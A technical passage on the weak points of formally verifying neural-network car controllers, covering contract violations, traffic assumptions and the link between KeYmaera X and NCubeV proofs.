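A network can also violate the contract by a tiny amount. In the braking example, the car may hold its speed only if the gap is more than 45 metres. A network that holds speed at 44.9 metres fails, but the cars would crash only if the front car braked fully at that moment and the controlled car waited a second and then braked with its minimum power. Even then, the impact speed would be only 1 m/s. The verifier counts this violation the same as one that leads to a crash at full speed.

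For the highway network with up to five cars, the contract also assumes that each additional car ahead is faster than the car behind it, so that the car directly in front of the controlled one can avoid a crash. The check therefore does not cover traffic in which cars are slower toward the front of the line, as at the end of a traffic jam.

The last weak point is the connection between the two proofs. KeYmaera X checks the proof about the hybrid program and NCubeV checks the network, but the theorem that combines them has been proved only on paper. Daggitt and colleagues add that no program checks that both tools use the same contract. In the highway case, KeYmaera X did prove that the simplified contract is equivalent to the derived one, which removes one possible source of error. Vehicle provided a machine-checked connection for the crosswind car, but it cannot yet do so here because it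 requires VNN-LIB 2.0, a standard format for verification queries that NCubeV does not support.
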